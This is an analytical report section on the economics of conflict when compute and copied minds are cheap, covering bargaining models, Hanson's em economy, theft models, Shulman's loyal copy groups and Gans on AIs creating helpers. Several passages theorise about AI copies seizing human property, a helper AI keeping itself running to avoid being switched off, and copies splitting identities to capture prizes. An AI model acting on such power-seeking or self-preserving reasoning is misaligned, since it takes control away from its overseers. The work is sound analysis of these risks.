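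If both sides can convert, neither is in long-term decline, but whichever strikes first may still gain an advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) restate Powell's point that holding back has the same effect as a sudden loss of power, because it lets the other side strike first. With a tenth of the value at risk, Powell's formula leaves no division that both sides prefer to attacking once the attacker wins more than about 56 per cent of the time.

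Secrecy can cause war even without a shift in power. Suppose a party must make its rival one final offer on how to divide a prize worth 1. If the rival has not converted, it would win a war half the time and will accept 0.45. If it has secretly converted, it would win 80 per cent of the time and will refuse anything below 0.72. Offering 0.72 always avoids war and leaves the party 0.28. Offering 0.45 leaves it 0.55 if the rival accepts and 0.18 if they fight. With these numbers, the lower offer is better unless the party thinks the chance of a secret conversion is above 73 per cent, so it will often risk war.

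### Capacity in place of standing arms

There is an equally good argument that fast conversion makes peace easier to keep, because a party that can arm quickly does not have to stay armed. In the standard model, two equal parties keep arming because each gains slightly by adding a gun if the other does not. If the rival can see the extra gun and match it before a fight, each side only loses a unit of butter, so neither has a reason to add one. This holds however few guns they start with, so two parties that can match each other in time could keep almost none.

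Between the wars, the United States had six munitions arsenals that could supply only a tenth of what an army of a million men would need, and the War Department planned to get 90 per cent of its munitions from civilian plants. Wanek notes that the planners had little experience of industry and wrongly assumed that these plants would be easy to adapt. From 1938 the government placed "educational orders", small contracts that let a manufacturer work out how to mass-produce a weapon. Winchester estimated that one such order brought full production of the M1 rifle forward by a year.

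A reserve of this kind also removes a cause of war unrelated to shifting power. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower expected deterrence of the Soviet Union to work, but worried that the cost of maintaining it indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If a country can deter an attack with factories that pay for themselves in peacetime, it has less reason to fight just to escape the expense.

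Both arguments fit into one of Powell's formulas. Let g₁ and g₂ be the shares of the two parties' joint resources that each spends on arms, and ω the fraction that war destroys. Let a be the advantage of attacking: a party's chance of winning if it arms for war and attacks, less its chance if the other does. When both parties are very patient, at least one of them prefers war if

ω < g₁ + g₂ + (1 − ω)a

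Reserve capacity favours peace by lowering g₁ and g₂, but fast and secret conversion raises a, which favours war. Suppose war destroys a tenth and each party spends 1 per cent of joint resources on arms. If a defender can match any conversion in time, a is close to zero, the right-hand side is about 0.02, and both prefer peace. If the defender can't, an attacker that secretly adds another 1 per cent has twice the defender's arms. With m = 1 it wins 67 per cent of the time, so a is 0.33 and the right-hand side rises to 0.32. The attacker gains more from secret conversion when standing forces are thin. If each party already spent 5 per cent, the same addition would give the attacker only a 55 per cent chance of winning.

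A defender has to convert its factories before the attack is decided. The United States had time to do this because Pearl Harbor did not put its factories out of action, and two oceans kept its enemies away from them during the changeover. But Germany attacked France on 10 May 1940 and defeated it before the end of June, so even a six-month conversion like Detroit's would have been far too slow.

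Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, was not sure that the United States had enough time. In *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of the board's February meeting with the trade press, he complained that the country had wasted its "golden months" before the war. He told the editors that a weapon made now was worth ten made in 1943.

An owner of convertible compute can switch it to defence in minutes, but only after noticing the attack, and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for much longer. Detroit was out of the enemy's reach, but an intruder on the same network as the reserve servers might disable them or take them over before their owner could switch them to defence. An owner who relies on a reserve therefore has to keep enough defences running at all times to detect an attack and protect the reserve until it is ready.

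## Robin Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson has written since the 1990s about an economy where employers could copy their best workers. In such an economy, Ford could have put a copy of its best engine builder at every machine.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that engineers learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells, before they understand how the brain works as a whole. They could then scan one person's brain part by part and run the complete model on a computer. The result, which he called an upload and later an em (short for emulation), would behave like the original person. He compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program.

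Hanson's argument about wages requires only copyable software that can do a person's job, so it also applies to AI agents. It doesn't depend on his assumption that designing an artificial intelligence from scratch would be harder than copying a brain.

### Why copying lowers wages

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she expects the copy's life to be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no childhood or law school and can start work at once. As long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, she and her copies will agree to further copies, and the extra lawyers push the wage down to that minimum.

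The lawyer doesn't need savings to copy herself, because an investor can lend each new copy the price of its hardware and the copy can repay the loan from its wages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her work brings in 100 a year, the hardware costs 20 a year, and she wants at least 5 a year for herself. A copy is worth making at any wage above 25, so copying continues until the wage falls to 25. If the hardware cost later drops to 10, the wage falls to 15.

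Even if most uploaded lawyers refused to take part, a few willing ones would be enough to push wages down, as long as there were too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Copies of a single person could take a large share of the jobs. The same would happen in a trade that no upload has learned yet, if wages there are high enough to cover the cost of training.

Economists call a wage of this kind Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful ways to adjust them. In a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on the economics website Econlib, Hanson adds that talented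 ems would not earn more than others, because the most skilled em would be as easy to copy as any other. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

Total wealth rises while wages fall. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows this with a standard growth model:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ, where L = H + U

Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K. Labour is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U, who can do the same jobs. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until one more earns the same as one more ordinary computer. From then on, everyone's wage follows the price of a computer, P:

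wage = (I + d)P

Here I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The wage depends on both because the owner of a computer has to earn back the interest and the loss in value. If a computer costs $10,000, the interest rate is 10 per cent and computer prices halve every two years (so d is about 35 per cent), the wage is about $4,500 a year. Two years later it is about $2,250.

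With figures Hanson considers cautious, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machine workers arrive and by 45 per cent a year afterwards. In the two years it takes the wage to halve, output grows to about two and a half times its earlier level. Human wages fall along with machine wages and may end up below what a person needs to live on. But people who own a constant share of the capital get richer, so in 1994 Hanson advised people to diversify their savings.

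### Who agrees to be copied

Hanson's argument seems to need minds that will work for a bare subsistence wage, which few people today would do. In his 1994 essay, he expects selection to produce them. As wages fall, only minds willing to accept less keep copying themselves, and their copies share their values far more reliably than children share their parents'. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with unusual and flexible values, since they are the most likely to repay loans.

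Hanson expects minds that invest well in skills and copies to overtake those that copy themselves most eagerly, which would gain in numbers at first but run down their wealth. Over many generations, the population would come to consist of minds that cut any spending that doesn't add to their long-run productivity.

Selection would also change attitudes to deletion. Suppose a new copy might earn a great deal but will probably run out of money, in which case the owner of its hardware will evict it. Some minds would refuse this gamble because they see eviction as death. Others would see it as little worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting the evening, since only the copy's experiences after the copying would be lost. Minds of the second kind could take more of these gambles, so Hanson expects them to become more common. In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies do most of the work.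 An em makes a copy at the start of the working day, and the copy ends or retires when the day's task is done. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three.

Developers may not need to wait for selection to produce AI agents that accept copying and deletion, because they can train agents to accept both. Soldiers with the same attitude would be unusually willing to take risks, an idea Carl Shulman later extended to copies that sacrifice themselves for their group.

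### Objections to the Malthusian step

Caplan points out that Malthus's model has failed for humans for centuries. Hanson had already argued in 1994 that people can't have babies as fast as modern economies grow, while factories could produce new hardware for uploads very quickly. This is a good answer, but it makes his argument depend entirely on how fast the factories can work.

In a longer Econlib review, Caplan doubts that ems could work nearly fast enough for the economy to double every month, as Hanson predicts in the book. Zoning rules could slow construction, natural resources could run short, and human workers would have to do any essential task that ems did badly. These are strong objections to monthly doubling, but they weaken the wage argument less, because free copying ties the wage to the cost of hardware, whether that cost is high or low. If a shortage raised the lawyer's hardware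 cost from 20 to 60, her wage would settle at 65 instead of 25. She would still keep only 5, and the owner of the hardware would get the rest.

A more serious problem is that a few sellers might restrict the number of copies. Hanson expects 1,000 groups of copies, which he calls clans, to earn most of the wages, and in 1994 he thought some families of copies would limit their own numbers to recover the cost of training. How much this matters depends on how many compete in each trade. A standard formula for identical sellers who each choose how much to supply gives a rough idea (the calculation is not Hanson's):

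wage = c / (1 − 1/(ne))

Here c is the cost of a copy, n is the number of competing clans and e is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when the wage rises by 1 per cent. If e is 2, a clan with no competitors charges twice the cost of a copy. With three clans the wage is 20 per cent above cost, and with ten it is about 5 per cent above. The wage argument therefore holds with a handful of competitors, unless they collude, but fails when only one developer has an AI agent that can do a certain job.

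Governments could also limit copying by law. Hanson thinks a ban in one country would move the business to another, and that a worldwide limit would need strong surveillance, which he considers hard to manage. He also allows for jobs that only humans can do, such as personal service from a real person. In a variation of his growth model, these jobs let human wages rise with output, but the wages of copies still fall. The economy in this variation doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

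In his other objection, Caplan accepts that wages will be low but disputes that the workers will be willing. Hanson thinks employers would rarely use pain as a threat, because they rarely do in skilled jobs now. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if threatened, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear motivated them well. He also expects em makers to choose docile people to copy. If he is right, wages could fall to hardware cost even if no mind would freely accept them, and the owners would decide whether ems fight.

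### Are cheap soldiers just cheap labour?

In the 1994 essay, Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in uploads, apart from the general dangers of sudden change. An uploaded soldier with a recent backup need not fear death, and if he is killed, his commander loses a body and a brain but not the soldier's experience. Hanson regarded this as the general fall in the price of labour, applied to armies. He thought it had little bearing on what he took to be the fundamental military issues, which were the cost of attack compared with defence and the speed of military build-up compared with economic growth.

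The earlier fixed-prize example partly supports him, because cheaper fighters left spending unchanged under the ratio form but could start an arms race under the difference form.

Convertible compute directly affects the second of Hanson's military issues. If an army needs new hardware, it can grow only as fast as factories can make it, and those factories also supply the rest of the economy. Diverting existing hardware is much faster. A country with 1 per cent of its hardware in military use could increase its forces a hundredfold by diverting the rest. Doing the same with new hardware would take almost seven doublings, or nearly seven months even in Hanson's economy. He was right that cheap labour alone doesn't determine how fast an army can grow, but it makes a large difference whether the army can run that labour on existing hardware.

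By 2016 Hanson's view of war was less neutral. In his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, he suggests that ems' poverty would lead to more war and their greater age to less. He expects large cities to mean fewer small wars but more big ones, and he notes that ems would still fear the destruction of war even if they didn't fear death. The summaries give no estimate of which effect is strongest.

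The book also treats theft of minds as a serious danger. Most ems fear that a thief who copied them could torture them, enslave them or learn their secrets. In 1994 Hanson imagined that a single stolen copy could become millions of slaves in hidden places. But slavery yields little profit when wages barely cover the cost of running a mind. If a mind earns 100 a year and its hardware costs 95, a thief who steals the mind and rents the hardware gains only 5 a year per copy, far less than he would gain by stealing the hardware.

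Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether ems would rise against humans. Hanson argues that groups who live and trade together seldom fight. For example, short people don't kill all the tall ones, partly because another group, such as people with blond hair, might be attacked next. Caplan replies that ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be about 40 per cent. Caplan made up the 0.5 per cent and assumes each generation's risk is independent, but he is right that a peace lasting many em generations could be short by human standards.

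### When low wages lead to theft

Hanson's 2016 suggestion that poverty leads to war has a basis in economic theory. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, working paper 2008, published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2011) adds theft to a standard model of trade. The model has two industries, one that relies more on capital, such as oil, and one that relies more on labour, such as coffee. Workers can also leave both and live by taking what others produce.

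A worker moves into theft as long as it pays better than a job. People stop moving when

S = wT / (rK + wL)

T is the number of thieves, S is the share of output they take, w is the wage, r is the return on a unit of capital, K is the amount of capital, and L is the total number of workers. The right-hand side is what the thieves could have earned in jobs, as a share of everyone's potential income. Extra thieves get in each other's way, so S rises more slowly than T.

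One of the paper's examples has 100 workers, 100 units of capital and S = T / (150 + T), where S is the share of output stolen and T is the number of thieves. If a unit of capital earns 60 per cent as much as a worker, there are 10 thieves, who take 6 per cent of output. If it earns 90 per cent as much, there are 40 thieves, who take 21 per cent. Theft rises because there is more to steal relative to the wage a thief gives up.

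A rise in the oil price would have this effect. The oil industry expands and draws capital from coffee growing, which sheds more workers per unit of capital than the oil industry hires at the old wage. Wages therefore fall, while the return on capital rises. Better technology in the capital-intensive industry has the same effect. In another of the paper's examples, a 5 per cent improvement in that technology raises total output, but larger improvements begin to reduce it because so many workers turn to theft.

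Copying also lowers wages, but it does so by adding workers. The table, which is this report's own illustration, extends the first example by doubling the number of workers and halving the wage. It holds capital's income at 60 and treats the 150 in the formula as the strength of the defences.

| Case | Workers | Wage | Strength of defences | Thieves | Share of output stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
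| Before copying | 100 | 1 | 150 | 10 | 6% |
| After copying, same defences | 200 | 0.5 | 150 | 170 | 53% |
| After copying, defences doubled | 200 | 0.5 | 300 | 20 | 6% |

If defences stay as they were, most workers turn to theft. If cheap copies strengthen the defences in proportion, a tenth of the workers steal and they take the same 6 per cent as before. Hanson's claim of neutrality therefore holds in this example only if copying lowers the cost of defence as much as the cost of attack. He named the relative cost of attack and defence as a separate issue, but it determines whether cheap labour is neutral.

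Hanson suggested that politicians tax uploads and their copies to compensate people who lose their wages. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, subsidizing honest work with a tax on capital reduces theft. By the same logic, taxing the wages of copies would increase theft. Hanson also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads could endanger the peace.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war is a good test of the theory. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) distinguishes two ways a change in income could affect fighting. Higher wages make people less willing to join armed groups (the opportunity-cost effect), while more wealth to seize makes fighting more rewarding (the rapacity effect).

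Dube and Vargas used data on 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, with separate counts of guerrilla attacks, paramilitary attacks, clashes and casualties. They tested whether, when a product's world price changed, violence changed more in municipalities that depended more on that product. World prices change for the whole country at once, so comparing years alone would have mixed their effect with everything else happening in the war.

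Coffee needs a lot of labour. When its price fell sharply in the late 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in municipalities that grew more of it. In a 2007 draft, Dube and Vargas attribute this to easier recruitment into armed groups. Oil needs much more capital and much less labour. When its price rose, local government revenue and violence rose more in the oil region. Dube and Vargas found the same pattern in six other agricultural and natural-resource sectors.

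This is good evidence that both effects exist, because a theory in which prosperity always brings peace, or always brings war, can't explain both the oil and the coffee results. Evidence from comparisons between countries is weaker. Economists disagree about whether falling commodity prices cause civil wars, and they find no significant effect when they count all civil conflicts, not just wars. Where they find an effect on wars, it is strongest for farm, forest and fishery products and statistically insignificant for minerals, metals, oil and gas.

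### The rent on the machine

A coffee picker who joins an armed group gives up only his own wage, but a copy that joins one also uses a machine that could have earned rent doing other work.

Suppose that a copy earns 100 a year and pays 95 for its hardware, leaving a net wage of 5. Somebody has to pay the 95 whether the machine works or attacks, so an attack is worthwhile only if it brings in more than the 100 that work would have earned. The copy's low net wage therefore doesn't mean that it has as little to lose as an unemployed coffee picker. If the net wage fell to 2.5 and the rent stayed the same, the threshold would drop only to 97.5. In Hanson's growth model, the wage equals the full rental value of a computer, so an owner who switches a machine to fighting gives up that value even when the mind running on it earns almost nothing for itself.

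This also weakens the link with theft in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, because that link holds only if theft uses more labour relative to capital than the economy as a whole. A software attack may use minds and machines in about the same proportions as ordinary office work. If so, a rise in what machines can earn raises both the cost of the attack and the value of the loot.

The rent deters an attack only if whoever decides to attack has to pay it. If an attack has a 30 per cent chance of bringing in 300 and otherwise brings in nothing, its expected return is 90. That is less than the rent of 95, so an owner who bears the whole loss will keep the machine at work. A copy that can default on its rent after a failure expects 0.3 × (300 − 95) = 61.5 from attacking and 5 from working, so it attacks. Eviction is a weak threat to a copy that thinks of being deleted as like forgetting a party. Rent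 also doesn't deter anyone who has stolen the machines, because they don't pay it.

Hanson proposed remedies for default that would help here too. Lenders could refuse to deal with any copy whose family includes a deliberate defaulter, or lend to the family as a whole. Courts could hold every copy in a family responsible for one member's crime, and families could buy insurance against the fines. Each remedy gives the family a reason to stop a member from risking somebody else's hardware.

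The rent falls as hardware gets cheaper. In the earlier example, it dropped from $4,500 to $2,250 in two years, while the economy grew to two and a half times its size. Using a machine to fight would then cost its owner half as much in lost earnings, and there would be more wealth to take. As in the table, the effect on theft depends on whether defenders use the same cheap hardware to protect that wealth.

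### Soldiers and equipment

Labour has become more expensive relative to equipment in modern times, and armies have responded by shifting towards equipment. In a group of ten European countries, the share of the population serving in the armed forces rose for about 900 years, peaked in the early 20th century and has fallen since. Over the past century, military spending as a share of output has regularly risen relative to military employment as a share of population.

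The usual economic explanation is that poor countries could spare few soldiers because they needed most of their people on farms. As farming became more productive, more people could leave the land and armies grew. Later, rising wages made soldiers expensive compared with guns and vehicles, so governments bought more equipment for each soldier. In a model built on this explanation, the share of people under arms eventually falls towards zero, but the share of output spent on fighting settles well above zero, so a fall in the number of soldiers need not mean that countries have stopped paying for war. The historical record is less clear on whether the spending share has settled, and the figures for early armies are rough estimates taken only from wartime.

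Copying would reverse the change in relative prices. Hanson expected lower wages to make employers use more labour and fewer other aids, and commanders would have the same reason to do so. The historical data imply that when soldiers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to equipment, armies use about 1.2 per cent more soldiers per unit of equipment. If that held for copies, a tenfold fall in their relative price would give an army about 16 times as many fighters per unit of equipment, but would raise the fighters' share of the military budget only from 50 to about 61 per cent.

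This estimate fits forces that need vehicles or robot bodies better than it fits an attack on a computer network. In a network attack, most of the equipment is the hardware that runs the copies, and a commander who wants another fighter has to find another machine.

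## Carl Shulman's groups of loyal copies

Hanson's copied lawyers each work for themselves. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered copies that work for one another. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms, a term also used for colonies of social insects.

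### Why competition would favour loyalty

One advantage of loyal copies is that they would accept being deleted, rather than trying to escape as a mind that feared deletion would. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. The owner of an emulation could save it at its best moment, run a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

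Deletion would also speed up training. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the ones that did best, and delete the rest to free their hardware. It could test changes to the emulation software in the same way, although most changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Shulman considers this selection more important than the gain from rested workers, because each generation of copies builds on the last.

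In a Malthusian market, a loyal group needs only a modest lead in earnings to outbid ordinary copies for machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary copy earns 100 a year and wants 5 for itself, while a copy from a loyal group earns 120 on the same machine. The ordinary copy can pay at most 95 in rent. The group can pay 100 and still make a profit, so it gets the machine.

The argument works only if some minds would accept these terms, and Shulman thinks such people already exist. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered whether a person would survive a machine that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards yes, and slightly fewer towards no. Somebody who regards deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Even a mind that cares only about its own future copies has a reason to make them loyal to each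 other. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C also care equally about each other.

A loyal mind could still change with experience, so Shulman proposes exhaustively testing one saved version, using staged situations and direct observation of its software, and making every copy from that version. The copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values can diverge.

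### Casualties, spoils and treaties

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Attackers who care about their own survival would each have to weigh a 90 per cent chance of death. A group of loyal copies would see these losses as no worse than everyday deletion, since it could restart the copies after building new hardware from the spoils of war.

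This example leaves out the cost of the machines. A group that doesn't mind losing members still needs the hardware they ran on, and a strike that destroys the rival may leave little to capture. If each power has 100 units of hardware and the attacker loses 90, it has to capture more than 90 to come out ahead immediately. If it captures nothing, it has to regrow from a tenth of its former size, which takes a little over three doublings. Hanson's economy doubles every month, so a patient group might accept that delay.

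Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state the claim more cautiously in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, saying that some superorganisms, depending on their motives, may have a military advantage if the group can recover and then pursue its aims better. They also say that killing a human population destroys a country's production, while an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware and its output.

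Suppose very patient parties each spend 1 per cent of their joint resources on arms. Under the earlier condition for war, one side will prefer a war that destroys 30 per cent of those resources only if attacking raises its chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points. If the war destroys 10 per cent, an increase of about 9 points is enough.

Punishment is also harder to use against a loyal group, because its members don't fear for themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to threaten the group's goals instead, or punish whoever created it.

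The same loyalty could help rivals keep an agreement. Suppose two governments, each staffed by copies from its own group, promise not to develop a dangerous technology. Each wants to inspect the other but doesn't want foreign inspectors to learn its secrets. Shulman proposes joint teams with copies from both groups, running inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. The inspectors could look at everything but send out only short, public messages, leaving no room for hidden code. Each inspector could independently alert the outside world to a violation. The team would regularly return to its saved state and forget whatever else it had seen.

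Inspectors of this kind could check which programs a data centre was running, which outsiders probably can't do. But each side has to trust the inspectors' software. Bostrom and Shulman note that if the two sides build an enforcement program together, one may hide a flaw that the other can't find. They suggest that the less skilled side design the program and the more skilled side inspect it. This works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough program. They also doubt that enforcement technology would help the two sides much in agreeing on terms.

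Shulman thought joint teams could eventually bind many groups into a "singleton", a single authority able to prevent war and unrestrained competition between emulations. It could enforce a democratic constitution or a permanent dictatorship with one loyal copy for every resident. He therefore wanted people to choose and test the first emulations carefully, so that the groups that grew out of them would have good values.

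### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that maintaining shared values takes more resources than Shulman assumes, and that groups can coordinate without them. He observes that in nature and in human organisations, loyalty is strong in small units and much weaker in large ones. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family do, and a firm's employees share aims more closely than a nation's citizens do. He suggests that the parts of a large system adapt to their own circumstances, and that their values may change as they adapt. Finding and removing the resulting differences could take a lot of resources.

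Starting every copy from one saved mind would prevent drift, but Hanson thinks it would also greatly reduce innovation. Copies that worked at different tasks would each learn something, but the group might have no easy way to merge what they had learned into one mind. It would then have to use a mind that was good on average but worse at each task than a specialist.

He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains at lower cost. Farmers have long had to use their land well or starve, whether or not they shared values. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. The economy would need property rights anyway, to protect ems from theft and enslavement by copies of other ems. Applying the same rules among copies of one em would cost little extra.

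This reply is more convincing for a peaceful economy than for a war. Contracts need somebody to enforce them, and the standard model has no enforcer. The amount of learning lost also depends on how long a task lasts. A group could send copies from one saved state on an hour-long raid, but in a campaign of several months it would have to choose between keeping them loyal and letting them learn.

Hanson later added that workers who do the same range of tasks would probably all be copies of one intensively trained em, which would help them coordinate a bit better. An army unit copied from one trained soldier fits this description. Hanson and Shulman therefore disagree more about whether loyal units could grow to the size of a state, or of the world, than about whether they would exist.

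### Could an AI trust the agent it creates?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans asks whether an AI would risk creating a stronger agent to seize resources for it. He starts from Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over every available resource to do so. Gans places this AI in a "jungle" economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, using force consumes no resources, and the weak can't band together.

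Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an AI built to accumulate power. It then faces the problem that its human makers faced. It will lose everything if three conditions hold:

- the new AI's interests differ from its creator's
- the new AI wants more resources than its creator, and everyone no stronger than its creator, hold together
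- the new AI is more powerful than its creator

The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it does without the helper and makes fewer paperclips than it aimed to. It still switches on AIs that do research, because they can't take its resources by force and would themselves avoid the risk of creating a power-seeker. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to get its resources through voluntary trade.

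The paperclip AI might try to build a helper whose goal is to hand over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain its work was finished. Being switched off is irreversible, so the helper would keep itself running and keep accumulating power with resources its creator wanted for paperclips.

Loyal copies would avoid this problem. If the paperclip AI copies itself, the copy has the same goal, and the first of the three conditions fails. Gans excludes this by assuming that improvement requires a specialist with a different goal. That may be true if the AI needs a new kind of mind to become stronger. But an AI already able to attack can become stronger by running more copies on more hardware. Gans says the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and still commit its later self to its original goal, but he leaves open whether it can.

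The jungle economy also makes betrayal as damaging as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI can make 100 paperclips alone and that a disloyal helper would bring in enough resources for 1,000. In the jungle economy, the AI would keep none of those resources and make no paperclips. If fighting were less decisive and the AI could expect to keep a fifth of the resources, it would make 200 paperclips and gain from creating the helper.

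### One claimant or many

A thousand copies of an AI on one owner's machines may act as one claimant or as a thousand, depending on their goals. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the copies all share the same aim if their goals are "non-indexical", meaning that the goals don't refer to whoever holds them. For example, any copy can serve the goal that the world should contain more paperclips. But if the goal is "keep me running", each copy aims to keep itself running, and two exact copies may fight over one machine.

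The standard model shows what is at stake. The following result extends the many-party contest that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, and the calculation is this report's own. Let n equal claimants each have an endowment R, and let each one's chance of winning be its own Gᵐ divided by the sum of everyone's. With B again standing for the total butter, the same steps as for two parties show that a claimant whose chance of winning is p stops adding guns when

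G = m(1 − p)B

Equal claimants each win with a chance of 1/n, and B is n(R − G). The condition becomes G = m(n − 1)(R − G), so the share of resources that goes into guns is

G/R = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

With two claimants, this is the earlier m/(m + 1). The table divides 1,000 units of compute equally among different numbers of claimants.

| Claimants | Share in guns, m = 0.5 | Share in guns, m = 1 | Butter left, m = 1 |
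|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 500 |
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 100 |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | 10 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.5 |

The share rises because each claimant bears less of the loss from making its own guns. With two claimants, one that gives up a unit of butter to make guns loses half a unit of expected income. With a hundred, it loses a hundredth of a unit, and the other 99 lose the rest.

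Suppose two owners each run a thousand loyal copies. The 2,000 copies form two claimants, and at m = 1 they put 50 per cent of their resources into guns. If every copy fought for itself, they would put in 99.95 per cent and produce almost nothing.

A loyal group may even do better against a loyal enemy than against divided rivals. Suppose one side has 1,000 units and acts as a single claimant, while ten rivals with 100 units each fight for themselves, again at m = 1. Each rival puts everything into guns. The united side buys about 414 guns, wins 29 per cent of the time and expects about 172 units of butter. If the ten rivals became one loyal group, each side would buy 500 guns and expect 500 units of butter. The rivals would gain too, since they expect only about 414 units of butter between them when they fight separately.

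These figures assume a free-for-all in which any claimant can take from any other. Disloyal copies may instead shirk, as the members of Hausken's groups do, in which case weak loyalty doesn't lead to more guns. The number of claimants rises only if copies can keep what they seize.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming stable groups makes conflict less severe, even when members later dispute how to divide the prize. If members could commit to a division in advance, conflict would keep falling as groups grew, and a single group of everyone would be best. But if managing disputes inside a group takes any resources, a group of everyone is generally not the most efficient. This supports Hanson's doubts about loyalty on a world scale. They also note that traditional hierarchies tend to reduce conflict inside a state but shift it to rival rulers. Similarly, the two owners with a thousand copies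 each have peace inside their groups, but half of all resources still go to guns.

### When one owner's copies count separately

Loyal copies can also affect a contest by competing as many contenders while sharing one pool of resources. In the ratio form, a contender with effort G has an impact of Gᵐ, so when m is below 1, doubling its effort less than doubles its impact. An owner can get around these diminishing returns by dividing the effort among k copies, if each copy counts as a separate contender.

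Suppose each copy uses up c units in overhead, such as the memory needed to hold its own copy of the model. Each then has G/k − c units left to fight with, and the owner's total impact is

k(G/k − c)ᵐ

More copies bring more impact until the overhead takes too much of the effort. The best number (this derivation, too, comes from no source) is

k = (1 − m)G/c

With m = 0.5, G = 100 and c = 1, the owner does best with fifty copies. Each gets 2 units, spends one on overhead and fights with the other, so the total impact is 50. A single fighter with all 100 units would have an impact of about 10.

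If the owner's effort doubles to 200, the best plan is to make 100 copies, with a total impact of 100, whereas a single fighter's impact would rise only to about 14. Each copy always gets c/(1 − m) units of effort, so extra effort goes into more copies of the same size. Total impact is therefore proportional to G, as it would be if m were 1.

If two equal parties with m = 0.5 can both split their forces, the share of their resources that they spend on guns rises from a third to a half. Each party's expected income falls from 67 to 50 for every 100 units of endowment. If only one party can split and each starts with 100 units, the party that can split wins about 72 per cent of the time, even though it buys only about 34 guns and the other buys about 44.

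Copying thus removes the diminishing returns that Hirshleifer's lasting anarchy depends on. This doesn't necessarily end the anarchy, because splitting raises the effective decisiveness only to 1, and in his model anarchy breaks down somewhat above 1. But splitting leaves little margin and brings incomes closer to the viability minimum.

Splitting doesn't help when m is 1 or more. At m = 1, fifty copies would use 50 of the 100 units on overhead and gain nothing. At m = 2, a single fighter with 100 units has an impact of 10,000, while ten copies with 9 units each after overhead have a combined impact of only 810. An owner should therefore concentrate its force in a decisive contest. High overhead also favors concentrating force, whatever the value of m. If each copy in the earlier example needed 50 units of overhead, a single copy would be best.

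Splitting also fails if the copies count as one force, which depends on why returns diminish. If they diminish because one agent can follow only one lead at a time, fifty agents can follow fifty leads, and each adds its full impact. But if they diminish because the target allows only a few password attempts per hour, fifty agents face the same limit as one.

### Rules for counting copies

When an authority hands out the prize, its rules determine whether a participant gains by splitting into several. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant poses as many. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example in which participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of identities each one has. The other participants have three identities in total, and each identity costs 0.1. A participant with one identity gets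 2.4 after costs, and a participant with two gets 3.8. By the same formula, the best number is 14, which brings about 6.8. If identities cost nothing, adding another always increases the participant's gain.

Requiring a minimum amount of progress doesn't stop an operator from gaining by using several names. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) examines prizes for open challenges in which anyone can register under any number of names. One rule divides the pool equally among all names whose total progress reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 points, one operator has made 90 points of progress, and a rival has made 10. The operator gets half the pool under one name, but nine tenths if it spreads its progress equally over nine names. Similarly, if there are separate prizes for first and second place, an operator with more than twice anyone else's progress can take both by splitting its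 progress between two names.

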